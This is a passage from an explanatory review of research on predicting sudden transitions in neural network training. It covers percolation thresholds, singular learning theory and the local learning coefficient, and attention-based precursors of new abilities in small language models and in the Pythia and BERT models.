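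To explain this last change, Lubana and colleagues drew the data as a bipartite graph, which has two groups of points and links only between the groups. One group contains entities and the other properties, and each pair that appears in training adds a link. Suppose the training sentences mention a walking lawyer, a walking man and a tall man. No sentence mentions a tall lawyer, but a path runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "tall", so the neural network has some basis for inferring that lawyers can be tall.

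At first the links form many small clusters. Percolation theory, the mathematics of how such clusters join up, shows that one large cluster starts to form when the share of possible links present passes a threshold. For E entities and K properties, this threshold is about

1/√(E × K).

There are E × K possible links, so the large cluster needs about √(E × K) of them. If training adds links at a steady rate and the number of entities stays fixed, the transition should come after a number of steps proportional to √K.

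The team varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800. The theory predicts that the transition takes about 1.6 times as many steps at the top of this range as at the bottom. When the team divided the step count by √K, the transitions in description accuracy lined up, and so did those in the probability the network gave to valid descriptions. The earlier stages did not move, as expected, because grammar and verbs don't depend on the number of descriptions.

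The point at which the model could unscramble descriptive sentences, however, shifted in proportion to K^1.5, or by a factor of about 4.2 over the same range. Lubana and colleagues did not explain this. The theory thus predicted the delay in learning the rule but not the delay in a task that uses the rule, and an evaluator is more likely to test the task.

The team developed the theory after observing the delay, although they derived the exponent of 0.5 mathematically rather than fitting it to the data. The theory also doesn't predict the step at which the first transition occurs. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the large cluster needs only about 4,000 links to form. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so at a batch size of 128, a rough calculation suggests that training would cover that many pairs within 130 steps. The observed transition took thousands of steps, perhaps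 because the network needs several exposures to each pair to learn the link. A developer would have to measure one transition before using the theory to estimate when it would occur on a dataset with more properties.

### From one setting to a real corpus

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the diversity of the data with a number they could set. Nobody has such a number for the text used to train language models. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a language corpus into tasks, let alone count them.

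Burstiness is easier to measure in text, but its effect is harder to interpret. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) discusses the link between burstier training sequences and better in-context learning, and suggests that burstier sequences may help because they contain less distracting text. Duplicated passages also raise burstiness but may make a model worse, so two corpora with the same burstiness could have different effects. The repetition boundary for induction heads had a similar problem, since the curve fitted to artificial text did not hold for web text.

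A corpus also contains many examples of some tasks and few of others, so a model can memorise in one area while it generalises in another. Chan and colleagues found this on a small scale in their Zipf experiments, where one network recalled common characters and copied labels for new ones. A map for a language model would need a separate boundary for each ability and would have to show how abilities depend on one another, as unscrambling depended on grammar in the artificial language.

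Even a narrow task can produce several mechanisms at once. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on arithmetic in which the symbols changed meaning between sequences, so the network had to infer each symbol's meaning from the equations in the prompt. Early in training, the main network did poorly on questions it couldn't answer by copying an earlier equation, but its accuracy on them then rose abruptly.

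The finished network combined several methods. It copied answers, including from equations with the two symbols reversed. It recognised the symbol that leaves the others unchanged, as zero does in addition, and it ruled out answers that other equations made impossible. Together with a partly learned method for chaining equations, these methods could account for most of its accuracy. A map that showed only the dominant method would therefore leave out much of what the network had learned.

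In the grokking experiments, where each symbol always stood for the same number, networks learned to add by rotating around a circle. Todd and colleagues found that their networks did not develop this kind of solution. A progress measure built to detect the rotation method would have missed these networks learning to do arithmetic in other ways.

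## Singular learning theory: predicted transitions and measured ones

Most of the boundaries described so far came from training many networks and recording what each one learned. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a way to calculate a boundary instead. It is a statistical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Its central formula shows when one solution should replace another as the amount of data grows. Researchers have used the quantities in that formula to look for transitions in neural networks, from toy models to language models with a billion parameters.

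### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics mostly studies regular models, in which each parameter setting gives different predictions and any small adjustment to the parameters changes the output. A straight line, whose parameters are its slope and intercept, is a regular model. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, which makes them singular. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a and then by b. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 both multiply the input by 6, as do infinitely many others.

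Around a trained solution, then, the parameters can usually move in some directions without changing the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how little of this freedom there is. Consider all the parameter settings near the solution whose loss is higher than the solution's by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume V of this set shrinks too, roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the LLC. (The exact formula also has a factor that changes only slowly with ε.) Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe λ as the number of bits of information needed to find a setting with half the excess loss. Four simple cases show how it works:

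| Excess loss near the solution | Settings with excess loss below ε | Size left when ε halves | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | An interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | 71% | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | An interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 84% | 1/4 |
| u² + v² | A disc of area πε | 50% | 1 |
| (u + v)² | A strip whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2) | 71% | 1/2 |

In the last case, raising u and lowering v by the same amount has no effect, so the two parameters count as one. A regular model with d parameters has an LLC of d/2, because each parameter contributes 1/2. A singular model has a lower LLC, so it behaves like a simpler model than its parameter count suggests.

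### When two solutions trade places

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting instead of settling on one. The starting probabilities are called the prior. After n examples, the learner multiplies each setting's prior probability by e^(−n × loss) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior.

The posterior probability of the region around a solution depends on the solution's loss and on how many nearby settings are about as good. After n examples, "about as good" means within roughly 1/n of its loss, and the volume of those settings is proportional to (1/n)^λ. The region's total weight is therefore about e^(−n × loss) × n^(−λ). Taking minus the natural logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

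free energy ≈ n × loss + LLC × log n.

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. In the free energy, loss is multiplied by n, the number of training samples, and complexity by log n. Since n grows much faster than log n, a simple solution with a higher loss can have the most posterior probability when n is small, then less than a more complex solution with a lower loss as n grows.

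Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and an LLC higher by 5. They trade places when 0.01 × n = 5 × log n, which happens at about 4,170 examples:

| Examples (n) | Advantage from lower loss | Cost of higher LLC | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | Simple |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | Complex |

The odds shift abruptly, from ten to one against the complex solution at about 3,910 examples to ten to one in its favour at about 4,430, although neither solution's loss or LLC has changed. But the formula omits smaller terms that can move the switch. If they added 5 to the complex solution's free energy, the switch would come at about 4,730 examples instead.

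The formula does not predict when a network will change during training. It describes a posterior as the number of examples grows, while gradient descent updates one parameter setting step by step, often using a fixed set of examples. The theory provides no way to convert 4,170 examples into a training step. A forecaster would also need to know the loss and LLC of the complex solution before the network reached it. Later work extends the theory to reinforcement learning, but the gap between the posterior and the training run remains.

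### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can calculate the volume of low-loss settings directly for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They start at the trained parameters and take many small steps that follow the loss downhill, with random noise added to each step and a pull back towards the start. They then compute

LLC estimate = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the start),

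where β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. If many nearby settings work well, the sampler keeps finding low losses and the estimate is low. For the losses w² and w⁴ in the table above, an ideal sampler with no pull back would give exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, list the weaknesses of this method of estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC). It assumes that the network is at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The true LLC of a transformer is unknown, so nobody can check an estimate against it. The researchers have more confidence in which of two estimates is larger than in the values themselves.

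### Tests on networks with known solutions

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the free-energy formula on a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it through a narrower layer. Theirs compressed six inputs into two numbers, so each input corresponded to an arrow in a plane. In many solutions, the arrows' tips formed a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and a hexagon all six.

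The hexagon's loss is about 30% lower than the pentagon's, but its LLC is higher (8.5 against 7) because representing the sixth input constrains three more parameters. Chen and colleagues calculated from the theory that the posterior should switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When they sampled from the posterior at different sample sizes, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

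They then trained the autoencoder by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss levelled off at values matching the known polygons, and whenever it dropped, the estimated LLC rose. The formula had correctly located the posterior's transition from pentagon to hexagon, and at 1,000 examples the posterior already favoured the hexagon. But they never saw a network make that transition during training. They suggest that the two shapes may be too far apart, or separated by a region of high loss, so that training rarely crosses between them.

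Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It holds that whenever training moves a network from one solution to another, the posterior also shifts between those solutions at some number of examples. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw in training and was inconclusive for two. The hypothesis would narrow down which transitions a forecaster should expect, but it would not give their timing or guarantee that they occur.

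The theory also offers an explanation for solutions that fade. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the regression networks that learn a general method and later memorise instead when the number of training tasks is intermediate. They trained networks on between 1 and 32,768 tasks, and on an unlimited supply. The general method faded in networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks and lasted in those trained on 362 or more.

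Their explanation uses the same trade-off between loss and complexity as Wurgaft and colleagues' equation, with the LLC as the measure of complexity. If extra tasks halved the loss gap in the earlier example to 0.005 and doubled the LLC gap to 10, the switch would move from about 4,170 examples to about 19,800, nearly five times as many. Wurgaft and colleagues' equation gives a factor of 16 for the same two changes if its exponent α is 0.5, though it counts training steps instead of examples. The switch comes later under both accounts, but their forecasts of how much later could be very different.

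To check the explanation, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of fully trained networks. Among networks that had memorised, the LLC rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of the general method at about the number of tasks where fading first appeared. Above 32 tasks it unexpectedly stopped rising, perhaps because the networks had memorised incompletely. The theory also doesn't explain why networks trained on many tasks never leave the general method, since the posterior should always favour memorising eventually. Carroll and colleagues suggest limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between training and Bayesian learning as possible reasons, but reach no firm conclusion. Other researchers had already reported the fading, so the theory explains a known transition, and it doesn't predict the training step at which the switch should happen.

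Grokking goes in the opposite direction, from memorised answers to a general method. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out that both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. This doesn't explain the long delay before the general method appears, because the number of examples stays fixed throughout. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the theory only to predict which solution the network should end up with, and treat the timing as an empirical question.

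For a two-layer network that learns addition modulo p with K hidden units, the derived local learning coefficient (LLC) of a typical general solution is K(3p − 1)/2. The estimated LLC of trained networks grew in proportion to both K and p, as predicted. The formula for a memorising solution gives a smaller value, at most pK/2, because it treats the first layer as frozen and counts only the second, so comparing the two formulas can't show that complexity falls during grokking.

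The evidence that the LLC falls comes from training runs with 100 random seeds. On average, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on new sums climbed, even though the researchers computed it from training examples alone. It peaked before the networks generalised, so it could serve as an early warning. But an observer can recognise a peak only after the estimate has started to fall, and an average over 100 seeds doesn't show how much warning a single run would give.

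### Stages in a small language model

Nobody has a list of competing solutions for a language model, so researchers use the LLC there as a detector of change. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, published in its final form in 2025, gave the full analysis of the "hidden" transitions that Timaeus had reported earlier. They estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and divided training at the plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped changing. Then they looked for changes in the model that matched each of the five resulting stages:

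| Training steps | Changes that accompanied the stage |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthen, and the LLC falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

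This method has an advantage over the progress measures for grokking because it can be used without first understanding the mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries from the LLC alone, and other random seeds gave similar ones. Their interpretation is less secure, since they chose which changes to look for after drawing the boundaries. They acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link in either direction between changes in the LLC and changes in the model.

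The method also locates a transition only after the model has entered the next stage, because finding a plateau requires estimates from both sides of it. Hoogland and colleagues did find one early sign. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to pass information to each other, before the model's outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. But the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had already seen the finished circuit.

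Hoogland and colleagues also found five stages in a regression transformer. During the third and fourth stages, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones, so average performance hid a loss of robustness. The LLC fell in both stages, possibly because many weights shrank to zero and no longer had an effect. The free-energy example describes only moves to solutions with a higher LLC, and the researchers say that fully explaining these falls is an open problem.

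A single estimate for the whole model can show only large changes. Wang and colleagues therefore refined the LLC by sampling the parameters of one attention head while holding the rest fixed. In the same 3-million-parameter model, the estimates for all the heads followed similar curves at first, then diverged. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as copying or matching brackets, ended with lower estimates than heads that had memorised many common phrases.

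Wang and colleagues also changed the data used for the estimate. The two induction heads had nearly equal LLCs on general text, but one had a much higher LLC on computer code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. When they removed each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without this head did tend to involve punctuation and other symbols. The internal measurement had therefore predicted something about the behaviour of a model that was already trained, but not about a later stage of training.

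Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derived a different signal from the theory. They measured influence, which is how much the loss on one example changes when a training example is given more weight. At a transition, the posterior is split between two solutions, and part of the influence is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability of the new solution. This part is largest when the two solutions are equally probable and for the examples on which they disagree most, so it could help to identify what is changing as well as when.

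Lee and colleagues confirmed the prediction in a toy network that learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning what animals have in common, but hurt once it was learning to separate mammals from birds. The influence between examples peaked as the network began to learn each new distinction. Retraining without particular examples gave the same pattern. In language models, they showed only that changes in influence coincided with already known stages.

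Such a signal would start to rise before the transition, but perhaps only shortly before. In the earlier numerical example, the complex solution has 1% of the posterior at about 3,640 examples, where π(1 − π) is 4% of its maximum. π(1 − π) peaks at 4,170 examples, so nearly all of the rise happens in the last eighth of the examples before the peak. In practice, the sampler also explores only the neighbourhood of the current checkpoint, so it would miss a new solution far from it.

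### Choosing data to change what forms

Researchers can test the theory more directly by using it to alter what a network learns. Wang and Murfet did this with susceptibilities. A susceptibility measures how a component, such as an attention head, would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the training data. To estimate it, researchers sample parameter settings near the trained ones and check whether the loss due to that component and the loss on that token rise and fall together. They collect the results in a table, χ, which gives

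change in structure = χ × change in data.

Wang and Murfet use the term "patterning" for working backwards from a desired change in structure to the smallest change in the data that should produce it.

They first applied it to the induction circuit of the 3-million-parameter model. The susceptibilities showed which tokens were most closely linked to the circuit, and many of these were the later parts of repeated phrases. Wang and Murfet then trained new models with the loss on these tokens multiplied by zero, one, two or four, using four models at each setting. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at zero, and they formed earlier and became stronger at two and four. This agrees with the finding that induction heads need repetition in the training text, but here the researchers identified the relevant tokens by measuring the network.

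In a harder test, Wang and Murfet trained networks to decide whether a string of parentheses was correctly nested. They left out of the training data every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but was badly nested, such as "))((". A network could then classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the two kinds of parentheses. Testing it on the omitted strings showed which algorithm it used, because a network that only counts accepts them all.

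Both methods had the same training loss, so the theory favoured whichever had the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities from 30 trained networks to find strings that would raise the LLC of one method more than the other. They generated more strings of each kind, added them to the training data, and trained 100 new networks on each version:

| Training data | Expected effect | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
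|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 31% |
| With more strings that are nested except for two extra closing parentheses | More networks count | 0.4% |
| With more strings whose counts are nearly equal | More networks check the nesting | 50% |

Both shifts went in the expected direction, and with the first set of added strings all 100 networks counted. The researchers chose the change in the data and stated its expected effect before they trained these networks, so this is a prospective test, unlike the studies of stages. But part of the explanation failed, because the nearly equal strings should have raised the LLC of counting and instead lowered the LLC of both methods, more so for nesting. The relative change still favoured nesting, but the added strings may also have affected training in ways unrelated to the LLC.

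Patterning predicts which mechanism will form, but not when. It also requires trained networks that already contain the mechanisms. A developer could use it to suppress an unwanted mechanism in the next training run, but would have to find that mechanism first.

### Measurements in larger language models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Tokens that followed their contexts for similar reasons tended to have similar susceptibilities, and an algorithm sorted them into 510 interpretable clusters. One cluster contained the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and another the full stops in abbreviations such as "U.S." Half of the clusters matched features that another interpretability method found in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. The clusters also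 stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that models of different sizes respond to the same patterns in text. The study measured only finished models, so it doesn't show when these responses form during training.

Most of the work described so far came from Timaeus and its collaborators. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) is by Ji, Wang and Sun at the University of California, Los Angeles. They note that other researchers had applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but without an independently identified mechanism to check the results against. Ji and colleagues supplied one for Pythia-1B. The task was to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, and the model learned it gradually and only in part, reaching about 60% accuracy.

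Removing or altering parts of the model showed that 26 components carry out the task. The model keeps track of which brackets are still open, and removing that information cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random information of the same size made little difference. The study then measured all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 other blocks) at all 154 checkpoints.

Their main geometric measure was the Fisher trace, which adds up how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in each of a component's parameters. It captures the ordinary curvature of the loss, which largely determines an LLC estimate made close to the trained parameters. They compared changes in the Fisher trace between successive checkpoints with changes in the component's causal effect, which is how much the predictions changed when they switched the component off. After they controlled for the model's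 loss, the size of its weights and the training step, the rank correlation had a median of 0.51 and was positive for 97% of components.

Most of the 0.51 correlation between a component's Fisher trace and its own causal effect reflects a trend shared across the model. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's Fisher trace with the median causal effect of all the components instead, the correlation was 0.50. The correlation was also only slightly higher for the bracket-matching components (0.56) than for the rest (0.49). A developer who tracked the Fisher trace would learn that components in general were starting to matter more or less, but little about which mechanism was forming.

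A second measure was closer to the LLC because it counts how many directions the data constrain. Its changes correlated with the causal effects of components outside the bracket mechanism (0.47), but barely with those of components inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a mechanism can strengthen along directions the data already constrain, so its effect grows while the count stays the same. The measure could therefore miss a mechanism that strengthens after it forms.

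The researchers also compared changes that happened over the same interval, so the correlations don't measure lead time. The link also may not hold outside the artificial task. In the finished model, ranking components by estimated LLC gave roughly the same order as ranking them by causal effect (correlation 0.64). On natural text containing brackets, where the researchers had not identified a mechanism, the correlation fell to 0.16.

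### Whether the LLC adds to ordinary curvature

Curvature takes less compute and less theory to measure than the LLC, but the two measures can differ. The loss w⁴, for example, has no curvature at its minimum, so a curvature-based measure would treat w as a free parameter, while the LLC is 1/4. Empirical results conflict on how often this difference matters in real networks.

Hoogland and colleagues found that curvature measures did not show the clear stage boundaries that the LLC did in their regression transformer. In Cullen and colleagues' grokking runs, total curvature and the LLC rose and fell together until the networks had generalised, after which the LLC kept falling while curvature rose. Curvature would therefore have been about as useful as the LLC for anticipating the jump in accuracy in those runs.

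Ji and colleagues made the most direct comparison by computing an LLC estimate and its curvature part from the same samples. At one typical setting, curvature accounted for all but about 0.03% of the estimate. They confined these samples to a region where the model's predictions barely changed. When they instead ran the usual sampler on Pythia-1B, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and altered the predictions. Pulling the sampler back hard enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected the prior and hardly depended on the data.

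This casts doubt on LLC estimates for large models, which may partly describe networks that no longer behave like the one under study. The estimates can still be useful. Ji and colleagues found that the estimate from the wandering sampler correlated at 0.46 with the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last open bracket was, while none of the measures confined to the region tracked that ability. Nobody has yet explained why, so a developer who used this signal would be relying on a correlation found in one model and one task.

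### Disputes about the theory itself

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argued that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. One defender granted in the comments that several points still needed a satisfactory mathematical treatment, but thought the theory had already removed most of the mystery. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré replied that most people want to know how a network will do after a limited number of examples, while the theory mostly describes what happens as that number grows without limit. He added that the alternative approach Skalse preferred could itself count as learning theory for singular models.

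Foré's distinction matters more for forecasting than whether the theory explains generalisation, because every training run uses a limited number of examples. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that the free-energy formula becomes exact with enough data, but objects that its errors could be enormous at realistic amounts of data because networks have so many parameters. The formula also requires some directions to be exactly free, whereas in a real network they may be only nearly free.

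Ji and colleagues' measurements of Pythia-1B give this objection some support. As the sampler became more sensitive to small differences in loss, the number of constrained directions kept growing, because the directions ranged continuously from tightly to barely constrained. The number would have settled if the data had constrained some directions firmly and left the others free. At this scale the LLC estimate depends on the sensitivity the researcher chooses, and there may be no single value to put into the formula. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem with their autoencoder because they could derive the LLCs of its main solutions exactly.

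Even people who find the approach promising think the theory is incomplete in two ways. It needs a version for gradient descent or another practical method, since exact Bayesian learning is infeasible for large networks. It also needs to explain what distinguishes transformers from other singular models, because the general theory applies equally to all of them. They also question the focus on transitions, since the theory would be valuable for safety if it could explain how networks generalise, whether or not abilities arrive suddenly.

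## Language models across sizes: do internal changes precede new abilities

Researchers can measure an ability and the internal structure behind it at each saved checkpoint of a language model to see which changed first. They can do this without a theory that explains the order. The results depend heavily on how closely the checkpoints are spaced and how the researchers score the ability.

### Supplying the missing attention pattern

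Besides the repetition task, Baherwani and colleagues gave Pythia models three others. The models had to complete a word that had appeared earlier ("atten-" followed by "tion"), continue a numbered list, and choose the right name in a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The main analysis used one prompt per task. The researchers counted an ability as present if the model ranked the correct token first at the final checkpoint, then searched for the earliest checkpoint at which it did so.

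They did this for five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. As in the repetition task, the jumps in the other three tasks were abrupt and varied in timing, but came earlier on average in larger models. In many runs, models with around 124 million parameters never learned to choose the right name.

To find out what had changed, the team transplanted attention patterns backwards in time:

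1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that solved the task and recorded every head's attention pattern.
2. They ran the same prompt through the preceding checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern with the recorded one.
3. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token.
4. They replaced the patterns of the highest-ranked heads together, using up to 16 heads.

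The transplanted patterns recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and replacing more heads had a stronger effect. On the repetition task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, and the model needed both heads. On the task with names, a head that had put much of its attention on "John" moved most of it to "Mary".

The earlier checkpoint could therefore already produce the right answer from the right attention pattern. It lacked only that pattern, which is why Baherwani and colleagues call attention a bottleneck.

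They studied this bottleneck further in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In one, each output bit depended on a few input bits, for example whether the number of ones in three particular positions out of sixteen was odd. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly each time the network found the right positions for another output bit. When the team raised the attention scores of the correct positions, the flat stretches disappeared. In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, networks made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with a similar boost to the attention scores they began to improve after about 100.

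Networks with more attention heads reached a lower loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it. This would explain why larger language models acquire abilities earlier. However, a one-layer network learned the task with the sixteen bits, while networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. A transition map based only on parameter count would not separate the effect of adding heads from the effect of adding layers.

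### Why the transplant gives no warning

The transplanted patterns came from a checkpoint that had already solved the task, so a developer at the earlier checkpoint would not have them. Watching a fixed list of heads would not be enough either, because the most influential heads varied with the prompt. Within one model of 410 million parameters, two repetition prompts shared on average only about 6 of their top 16 heads, though this was more than the one or two expected by chance. The ability also appeared at different training steps for different prompts.

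If the rest of the network is ready long before the attention pattern forms, testing for that readiness might give developers some warning. But Baherwani and colleagues report transplants only into the checkpoint immediately before the jump, so nobody knows how much earlier transplants would have worked. More closely spaced checkpoints could also show whether the attention pattern changes before the output does. This is feasible, because the team tested the abilities of some newly trained models with 160 million parameters every ten steps, though it did not report when those models' attention patterns changed.

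An accompanying essay, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), goes further and states that we cannot predict exactly when an ability will appear in a run. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that model size and training recipe are not enough to predict the timing, which differs widely between runs that share both. A measurement taken during the run might still predict it, but the experiments did not test this.

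The essay also attributes the differences between runs to their initial parameters. But the seeds in *PolyPythias* also changed the order and packing of the training data, which could explain some of the variation.

### Structure that formed before the ability

The clearest case of an internal structure appearing before a new ability is in BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied attention heads that link a word to its grammatical neighbours. When the model predicts the hidden word "nests", for example, one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". The researchers measured how often such heads picked out the same links as a grammatical analysis of the sentence. They also gave the model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one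 containing an error, and tested whether it preferred the grammatical one.

In all three of Chen and colleagues' runs, this syntactic attention rose sharply and levelled off before accuracy on the sentence pairs began to rise sharply. Both changes happened as the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, so the rise in attention came at most about 10,000 steps before the rise in accuracy. The sharp changes also appeared with continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring did not produce them.

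The order alone could be a coincidence, so they trained further models with an extra term in the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Syntactic attention during training | Loss | Accuracy on sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |
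| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither sharp rise clearly appeared. This is much better evidence that the structure is a precursor than timing alone, because preventing the structure also prevented the jump that normally follows it. But the models' 67% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they learned a good deal of grammar in some other way, which a monitor that tracked only syntactic attention would have missed.

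The level of syntactic attention was also a poor guide to how good a model would become, since Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the two across finished BERT models with different seeds. In the models with the reward, accuracy began to rise sharply before syntactic attention had levelled off, which suggests that syntactic attention only has to pass some threshold for accuracy to rise. To predict the rise, a developer would need to know that threshold in advance, but Chen and colleagues dated each rise by finding where the curve bent most sharply over the whole run, which is possible only after the run has finished.

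A precursor can also fail to appear. When the researchers used a penalty to suppress syntactic attention, the models began to rely on another strategy at around step 6,000. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before then, syntactic attention still formed, and after a brief suppression it formed earlier than usual. If they waited until the other strategy was established, syntactic attention never rose sharply.

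Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a longer delay between structure and ability. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and home city. Every sentence named the person and the type of fact before giving the fact, so the model's prediction of the fact tested its recall. The test biographies described each person in wordings the model had not seen used for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

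The model first learned which answers were common overall, such as which cities appeared most often. Its loss on the facts then stayed at the level of a model with no information about any individual, before it began to learn who was born where. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

During the plateau, the model was learning which words to attend to. Such models recall facts in several steps. Early attention layers combine the parts of a name, the layers in between retrieve facts about that person, and late attention layers select the fact needed to complete the sentence. Until this last step works, the training signal from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the name, so learning is slow. Attention to the name was low at first, while the model was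 learning the overall statistics, and then rose throughout the plateau.

To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues saved attention patterns from different points in one run and trained new models with those patterns imposed from the start. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau altogether. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network, because they focused on the type of fact rather than the name.

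This signal has two advantages over those in the earlier sections. First, attention to names rose while the loss on the facts, already a smooth measure of the output, stayed flat. With induction heads, a smoother measure of the output would have given almost as much notice as looking inside the model. Second, other researchers had already worked out roughly how language models recall facts, so a developer could choose this measurement before training began, unlike the progress measures for grokking. However, Zucchet and colleagues did not turn the signal into a forecast, and nobody knows what level of attention to names would mean that recall is about to start.

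The same precursor would also predict an unwanted behaviour, because the models began to give overconfident answers about people who had never appeared in training as soon as they learned facts about individuals.

Ordinary text would make the signal harder to interpret. In the main experiment, every person appeared equally often, so the model was ready to learn about all of them at around the same time. Real people and places vary widely in how often they are mentioned, and the model may form the circuit from common ones long before it learns about rare ones. Attention to names might then show that the model can recall facts in general, but not when it will learn a particular fact.

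### Timing in larger models

Before using a small model's transitions as a guide to a large model, a developer needs to know whether transitions move as models grow. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters throughout training. The four tasks were choosing the right name, as in the John and Mary sentence; completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year; choosing the right pronoun; and matching verbs to their subjects.

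Tigges and colleagues found that abilities developed after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes, which seems to conflict with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger models learn earlier. The size ranges explain part of the difference. Tigges and colleagues also saw the smallest models learn more slowly on some tasks, but the gain from size stopped beyond about 70 million parameters on the task with pronouns and 160 million on the task with years. On the task with names, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model.

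On a map of training time against model size, the boundary for choosing the right name would move earlier in training as models grow, level off, and then move later again at the largest sizes. A developer who extended the trend from the five sizes that Baherwani and colleagues studied would have predicted that the largest models learn fastest. Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of size for induction heads, so each ability may need its own boundary.

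Tigges and colleagues also looked for the attention heads responsible for two of the tasks in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens, or about step 1,000, and the ability to choose a later year followed immediately. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the name task. That window covers only about four checkpoints, so "just before" may mean only one checkpoint earlier.

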